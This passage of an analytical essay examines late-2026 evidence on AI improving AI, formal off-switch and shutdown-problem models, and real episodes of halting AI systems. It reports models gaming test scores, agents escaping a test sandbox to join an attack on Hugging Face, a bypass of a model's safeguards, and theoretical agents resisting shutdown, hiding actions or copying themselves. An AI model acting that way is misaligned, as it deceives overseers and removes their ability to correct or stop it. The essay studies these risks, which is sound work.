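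Anthropic also tested judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and had models propose the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Because the test included only moments when the human had chosen poorly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The increase does suggest that the models' judgement is improving along with their other abilities.

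Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI contributes to its research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. It credited its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. AI's contribution may have grown quickly in those weeks, or he may have used the term for any help that AI gives researchers. The October report deserves more weight because it included figures.

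Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI models can innovate. It chose a training technique from a recent paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen the paper to invent a method that worked as well. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent if you ignore how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance.

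Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concluded that a person would have to check everything such a system produced, which cancels much of the benefit. Two newer models that appeared to have memorised the paper still fell short of its result, so they had trouble carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it.

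This is the best evidence for Newport's view that self-improvement remains a slogan, but it covers only one technique, which Epoch picked because it had worked. Most human researchers with the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to match that technique. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a follow-up on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, points out that most tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, while real research is messier. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering needed to answer unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both answers. So by late 2026, AI could do most of the work of AI research but could not yet be trusted to run it. The main disagreement about dates is whether it will take one year or thirty for AI to reach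 that point.

### Whether progress is speeding up

If AI were already improving AI, progress should be accelerating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic looking for such an acceleration. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help probably caused most of the change. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion partly on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

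OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models made a similar jump only in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, suggests an alternative to METR's explanation, which is that Anthropic adopted the same training method later. If AI were speeding up research throughout the industry, one would expect the leading models' rate of improvement to have doubled a second time, and it hasn't. That doesn't rule out METR's explanation, since Anthropic may have used AI to make its late jump.

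OpenAI published a different measure in November 2026. Language models learn first by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed tracking how well they do it. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A model reads text it hasn't seen and gives a probability *p* to each successive word or piece of a word. For a text of *N* pieces,

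log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>).

Language models can be scored on how well they predict the next piece of code, with lower scores being better and zero being perfect. According to figures in Huxiu, GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing major mathematical results. If the scores use natural logarithms, the three models gave the correct next piece a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. The last model could do mathematics that the first couldn't begin, though its typical probability was only about 10 percentage points higher.

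In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the score reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

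That calculation gives a date for a score, but nobody knows which abilities will come with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. The measure also ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of ability and GPT-4o only 127. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's curve and makes the same objection to relying on loss alone.

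The sudden change of speed may have come from human researchers clearing a backlog and then using computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI had struggled to improve pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving together. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) treats the backlog as the leading explanation. If so, the steep fall would end once the backlog was gone. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small.

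Broader indices of ability haven't shown a matching break, either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, though this is still a hypothesis.

The evidence for rapid progress is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI is causing it. Even without any feedback, the older pace was fast. The length of software tasks that models could complete reliably had been doubling every seven months, and by June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. But Bengio and colleagues thought that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue as before, or accelerate dramatically if AI sped up its own research. Kapoor contributed to their report,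 so this uncertainty isn't confined to people who fear an AI takeover.

### Robots and other routes to power

A system that only proves theorems cannot handle physical objects. Two results from November 2026 measure AI's progress on physical tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a real humanoid running its specialised models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success.

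The simulated test is more surprising because OpenAI built that model for language and software. The result suggests that some general ability carries over to controlling a body, but a simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and people walking past. The factory result is real, but it covers one narrow job in a building designed for it.

Neither success rate is high enough for long unsupervised work. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds 96 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 50 actions in a row. One that succeeds 61 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of completing five. Robots can often try again after dropping a part, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty of packing boxes. They are more accurate for repairing a high-voltage transformer, where one mistake may destroy the equipment.

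Mueller's point about physical limits therefore still holds in late 2026. AI runs on chips, power stations and cooling systems that people build and repair, and no existing fleet of robots could take over that work. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its own electricity. Progress in robotics could change this, but factories have to build each robot, so making enough of them should take longer than copying a program and would be much easier to notice.

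However, takeover doesn't have to begin with robots, because a system that could earn money, break into computers and persuade people could get humans to do the physical work. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had already broken into real companies' systems during tests. It is less certain how persuasive AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written material could match human writing in experiments on influence, which is consistent with that prediction. But matching a skilled human persuader may be enough if the system can hold a million conversations at once.

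Intelligence is distinct from power, but that protects people only while they keep the power. A company that lets AI agents write its code, run its servers and spend its money has handed over some of it, usually because the agents are cheaper or quicker. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge by supervising these systems. Anthropic's engineers already direct and review coding work they once did themselves, and Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can read it. The company would then have to slow the work down or let more code through unread.

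## What formal models say about machines and off switches

The more work a company gives to AI agents without reading the results, the more it depends on being able to stop them. Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power only in passing, in a BBC talk on 15 May 1951 that survives in *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture* (1951). He thought that a machine able to think might think better than people do. He expected the human species to feel greatly humbled even if people kept such machines under control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments".

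Nearly seventy years later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell found that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common reply he heard from AI researchers. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he answered that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He compared switching it off to beating the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

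This reply assumes both that the machine could outwit people and that it would have a reason to. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, denied the second assumption, writing that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Researchers test that claim with formal models, in which a machine is an agent that has goals and chooses whatever serves them best. They then work out what the agent would do about its own off switch. In these models, "wants" and "prefers" describe a pattern of choices, not feelings.

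### From a goal to a reason to stay on

In a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for why a machine might resist being turned off. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and which chooses the actions it expects to lead to the most good chess. The robot can predict that it will play no chess without power, so it rates any future in which somebody turns it off as bad. If it could make that future less likely by hiding the plug or copying itself to another computer, it would do so, unless something else it values counts against it. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

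Real chess programs don't behave like this, because the argument applies only to agents that know people can turn them off and have some way to prevent it. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go superbly. MuZero doesn't model the possibility of being shut down, and it couldn't prevent it anyway. The argument does apply to agents that understand the wider world and can act in it, which AI companies are now trying to build.

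Omohundro used chess only as an illustration, and thought the same reasoning applied to almost any sufficiently powerful AI system, whatever its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine would not automatically adopt good goals. He also argued that many different goals would give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. Because these means "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations, Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

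The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that such means are useful but rejects the inference. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's robot resists its owner partly because Omohundro gave it no goal except chess. If it also gave enough weight to obeying its owner, it might let her switch it off.

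Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that the argument for existential risk needs a stronger claim, that the agent would resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have, such as raising a shop's profits, which requires living customers.

This narrows the argument considerably, but it assumes that the agent can foresee the catastrophe. The AI in Bradley Love's story about the nuclear arsenal was trying to serve the president, but it ignored his order to stand down because it had misread the situation. Better goals wouldn't have helped it.

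Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney (2025), defends part of Bostrom's thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He asks what anyone could predict about an agent whose goals are completely unknown, and he represents that ignorance by picking the goals at random. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that people often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power. For example, one option might bring an agent money and another a trusted job. Each makes possible some things the other doesn't, so predicting the choice requires knowing the agent's goals.

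The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it liked. The thesis is therefore less informative about the agents that researchers can test today than about the powerful ones that people fear, which makes it hard to check before such agents exist.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also picks an agent's desires at random but gets a more limited result. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping one's present desires, but Tarsney reports that Gallow doesn't count power among the goals on which agents converge. The second bias could still cause trouble, because an agent that protects its present desires has a reason to resist retraining.

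### The off-switch game

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that neither resists nor seeks being turned off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to solve it by adjusting an agent's goals so that it would gain nothing by interfering with the switch. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off, which is not what an owner wants.

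*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do whatever a particular human values but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to her is *U*, and it has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by telling her the plan and waiting while she decides whether to switch it off.

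Suppose the human knows *U* and chooses rationally. She lets the robot go ahead if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative, so deferring is worth either *U* or 0, whichever is greater. The robot doesn't know *U*, so it compares averages over the values it thinks possible, written E:

- acting is worth E[*U*];
- switching itself off is worth 0;
- deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be less than that of either alternative. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

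A hypothetical household robot is deciding whether to clear out its owner's attic. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would be pleased, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that it would throw away something she treasures, worth −20. Acting without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, the owner will approve the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

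The robot keeps its switch in working order because it can learn something about *U* from the owner's decision. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, the robot would learn nothing about *U*. Deferring would then be worth some average of −2 and 0, so the robot would do better to turn itself off at once.

A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from its owner, so it gains nothing by deferring to her. If it is sure the plan is worth +10, acting gives it 10, and so does deferring to a perfectly rational owner. If it is sure the plan is worth −20, it can switch itself off and get 0, the most that deferring could give it. If there is any chance that she will decide wrongly, deferring lowers its expected payoff. Russell, who helped devise the game, therefore wants engineers to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective.

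### When the human makes mistakes

The result changes once the owner can make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she makes the wrong decision, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*), and a bad plan that she lets through contributes −0.4 × 20 × *e*. Deferring is worth the sum, 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off, which is worth 0, as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

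The robot defers to its owner even when she is wrong 43 per cent of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot turns itself off, which is inconvenient but safe. This result depends on the robot's doubts about its own plan. The table keeps the values +10 and −20 but makes the robot more confident that its owner would be pleased.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops paying | What the robot does above that rate |
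|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Acts without asking |

The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it takes to make it bypass the switch. Sometimes a robot should bypass human control, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. They also warn that designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything, because it would be useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

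The sharpest criticism comes from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first raises the average to only 40.5, even if Alice's answers are always right. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking.

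Alice's answer may mislead Rob for many reasons. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Designers could try to make Rob believe that people never mislead it, but it would then do badly at any task that requires an accurate picture of human psychology. Neth's example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another.

Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for Rob to overrule Alice when she has probably made a mistake, if Rob's starting beliefs about her are reasonable. But the off-switch game made Rob uncertain because nobody knows how to write down exactly what people value. Giving Rob the right starting beliefs about those values is also difficult, perhaps equally so, and I know of no answer to this problem in the original model.

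Neth also questions whether an agent would always want to learn more. An agent may refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case, because the information might mislead it, or if it doubts it will process new evidence correctly. These arguments show that the guarantee has exceptions, but not how common they would be. Neth replies that one exception may be enough if the action is irreversible, and he borrows an example from Russell in which a machine fixes the climate with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

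The game also assumes that the human can judge the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI with private information may sometimes avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. Suppose a machine in a power station can tell that an alarm is false, but the operator can't. She would respond to the alarm by switching the machine off, so it serves her better by preventing this. But she can't distinguish this machine from one that has disabled its switch for a bad reason.

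Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. If it could learn the same thing by reading her messages, it might disable the switch, read them and then decide for itself.

### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, doesn't assume that the agent is trying to help anyone. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. His first theorem is that the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause the pressing if it prefers the other outcome.

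The theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It predicts its own later choices and plans accordingly.
3. It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such and cares only about the results.
4. If it finds two prospects equally good, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
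6. It prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves its off button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody presses it. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, lowering the chance has 9.4 and raising it has 4.6, so the agent lowers it. If the two values were swapped, the agent would try to get itself shut down.

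This is unsurprising once the agent has a preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem explains why a useful agent can't easily avoid having one. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and, for any given length of life, always prefers to discover more of them. Its life can be short or long, and it can discover from zero to five facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. It prefers a short life with four facts to a short life with three, so it must also prefer the short life with four to the long life with two. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. The agent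 can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it prefers either the short life or the long one.

The third theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to control the button. A reasonably patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, so it would give up today's 50 and work on preventing a shutdown if that let it discover the 101. More patient agents would give up more. But making an agent less patient would also make it less useful for long projects.

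Thorstad's main objection is that nobody in this scenario has asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once somebody asks. The request also gives the agent evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose an agent thinks that carrying on has a 99 per cent chance of doing good worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −500. Carrying on is then worth 4.9, and shutting down is worth 0, so the agent prefers to carry on. If an urgent request raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 5 per cent, carrying on is worth −15.5, so the agent prefers to stop.

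Thorstad disputes what the agent would prefer at the moment when shutdown matters. This doesn't refute Thornley's first theorem, which implies that an agent with those new beliefs would help to get the button pressed. He also argues that an agent that respects people's wishes would mind the act of disobeying a request, apart from its consequences, which violates the third condition.

But the request changes the agent's mind only if it trusts the person and counts the disaster as a loss. The paperclip maker would learn that people object to its plans, which doesn't affect the number of paperclips. A very confident agent might decide, like Neth's Rob, that the person had made a mistake. An agent that minds disobeying requests but not concealment has a reason to hide what it's doing so that nobody asks it to stop.

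Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Trainers could penalise an agent whenever it blocked someone's way to the button, and eventually it would stop doing so. But it could still resist shutdown by misleading people about its behaviour, threatening them, building a decoy button or copying itself elsewhere. Nobody can yet inspect an AI system well enough to tell whether it has learned a general aversion to tampering or just a list of forbidden tricks. Even a general aversion might be too weak to stop an agent that saw an unusually large opportunity.

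Thorstad replies that people would need this special training only if the agent were already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore warnings, which he considers very different from falling short of perfect obedience. His dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". This is a fair objection to inferring extinction from imperfect alignment. But the dog comparison is less reassuring, because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how badly they can behave.

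Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, so that they have no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer one. Thorstad objects to what such agents lose. In his example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. The specially trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, which none of these models can estimate.

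### Goals that training leaves undetermined

Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, by rewarding some behaviour during training, and the same behaviour may fit several different goals. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the end equally, and the agent had learned the second goal, which the researchers hadn't intended.

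*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many simple environments most goals favour keeping options open, including by staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this result to agents that don't choose perfectly. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) also builds on the 2019 paper and examines how many of the goals that fit an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

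The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a goal gives an agent 5 points for shutting down, which it can do only once, and 1 point each time it visits a certain room. If the agent expects the equivalent of three visits, the room is worth 3 points and shutting down is better. If the two rewards are swapped, the room is worth 15 points and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent stays on. Training never covered shutting down or visiting the room, so both goals fit the training equally well.

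With *n* such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to *n* different goals that favour staying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least half with one room and at least 90 per cent with nine. This fraction is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit, which Krakovna and Kramar list as a simplifying assumption. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it cares a great deal about the future, and that nothing it can reach from the new situation appeared in its training.

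Thorstad disputes the assumption that every goal that fits a system's training is equally likely. A person who finds someone's pet albino snake unattended could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Even if they have never faced this choice before, they will probably walk away, because they have learned that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Adding more bad options doesn't make them much more likely to choose one. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general ideas from their training, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

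He is right about the fraction. Adding rooms to the model pushes it towards 100 per cent, but nobody would think a real system more dangerous because its building had more rooms. His objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that good behaviour in training can fit more than one goal. Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that an agent with bad goals might behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise it otherwise. Such an agent would also have learned a general lesson, to behave while somebody is watching, so showing that AI systems generalise well doesn't show which lesson they have learned.

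Thorstad notes that many known cases of agents learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make such errors rarer. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Russell's original version of the example assumed that a machine might not understand what people mean by such an instruction. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it does understand, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had a laboratory.

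### From possible agents to actual ones

The theorems don't conflict, because they describe different agents. An agent with one fixed goal, some foresight and a way to interfere will resist shutdown, while one that wants to help, doubts its own judgement and trusts a competent human will accept it. So LeCun was wrong that resistance has to be built in deliberately, but Russell went too far in claiming that a machine will have subgoals such as resisting shutdown whatever objective people give it.

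Nobody has shown which description fits the AI systems that companies sell. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in his paper. A language model might pursue a goal consistently during a single task and have no goal that lasts beyond it. Laboratory tests of shutdown and real attempts to stop AI systems provide more direct evidence on this question than another theorem would.

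The models also contain no dates, and Turner and colleagues say they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. The models bear on the probability of takeover, specifically on the last link in Alan Winfield's chain, where people fail to switch the machine off. Anyone who put the probability of that failure near zero because any machine has an off switch should raise it, and anyone who put it near one because any clever machine will fight for survival should lower it.

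An agent with a reason to disable its off switch may have no access to it. Even a perfectly obedient agent may do great damage if its owner never uses the switch. In these models, patience and confidence make an agent more useful but harder to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that strengthening a robot's incentive to accept oversight can reduce the value it produces, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Thornley worries that if developers can't build agents that are both useful and easy to shut down, they may settle for useful ones.

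## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped

In the formal models, a person either presses a stop button or leaves it alone, and the theorist works out how the machine responds. Real emergencies can go wrong before anyone touches the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the moving steps pulled his shirt tight around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. None of them pressed the marked stop button beside them, which anyone could use. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

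The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses this accident to argue that stopping a machine depends on people and institutions as well as on a switch. For an AI system there are four steps:

1. Somebody notices that the system is doing harm or is about to.
2. Somebody decides that the evidence justifies a stop.
3. Somebody has the authority to order it.
4. Somebody cuts off every running copy.

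The escalator riders could see the man, needed nobody's permission and had only one machine to stop, but they failed to decide to stop it. Eric Schmidt's version of the switch-off argument takes for granted that people will see the problem, decide to act, have permission and be able to stop every machine involved. Three cases from 2026 show how these four steps went in practice.

### The June withdrawal

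On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions, and both were offline by the end of the week. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that passed requests about computer attacks, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to say it had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat it didn't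 describe.

The models stayed available until a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. They lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and about a day after Amazon's call.

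This is good evidence for the switch-off argument. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, yet withdrew it in an evening. But the company knew where the model was running, controlled access to it and obeyed the order. Fable also did nothing to prevent its withdrawal, and nobody had expected it to, because officials were worried about people misusing it. The episode tested whether people could complete the four steps when the machine didn't interfere.

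The hardest part was deciding whether a system needed to be stopped. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model only what ordinary defenders would ask. An administration official answered that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

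If Anthropic was right, the government removed an ability that attackers could easily have found elsewhere. In the off-switch game, this would be the human pressing the button by mistake. If the official was right, the demonstration mattered less than what else a stronger model might do once someone bypassed its filters. The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be to warrant action, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only afterwards.

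The government also had to improvise. No American law specifically allowed it to halt an AI model, so it used export controls, which normally restrict what foreigners can buy. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

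### Whether companies hesitate

Many people doubt that a company would turn off a profitable system in time. The company would lose revenue immediately and might lose some customers permanently. If the shutdown prevented a disaster, most of the benefit would go to other people, and nobody could prove that the disaster would have happened.

Suppose a ten-day pause would cost a company $200 million, while leaving its model on carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the pause is worthwhile for society. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, so it saves money by leaving the model on.

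Anthropic had a lot at stake in June. Investors had valued it at $965 billion the month before, and it had filed to go public, racing its rival OpenAI to do so, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company let the 90-minute deadline pass and acted only when it had a legal order, as the sceptics would predict.

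A company that honestly believed the alarm was false might have done the same. Anthropic had examined a demonstration of the technique and thought it trivial. The financial incentives were also mixed, since Bove notes that open hostility with the government could have obstructed the share sale. One episode can't show whether a company acted from self-interest or sincere disagreement, especially when either would lead to the same action.

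In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no real bypass, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down. He argued that the White House needs to be able to demand that a model be taken down when it has a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it says there is an emergency. A company that waits to be persuaded is judging its own product. It may judge honestly and still be wrong, and in a real emergency it could spend the first few hours arguing.

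Companies have been more willing to pause models that aren't yet on sale. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with a model called Astra wherever that work didn't meet stricter security controls, because the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest danger level for computer attacks. Anthropic disclosed that it had undone part of a model's training in February after finding that the model was gaming its tests. The companies lost time and computing power through these steps, but they didn't take a product away from paying customers.

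Once people depend on a model, they also press for its return. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Fable's absence, then 15 days long, "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and even for early users without technical training, although Anthropic's other models still worked.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, had to stop an intruder it couldn't identify, whereas in June everyone had known which system to stop.

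OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test its models' full ability to attack computer systems. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. They escaped from the test environment to the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

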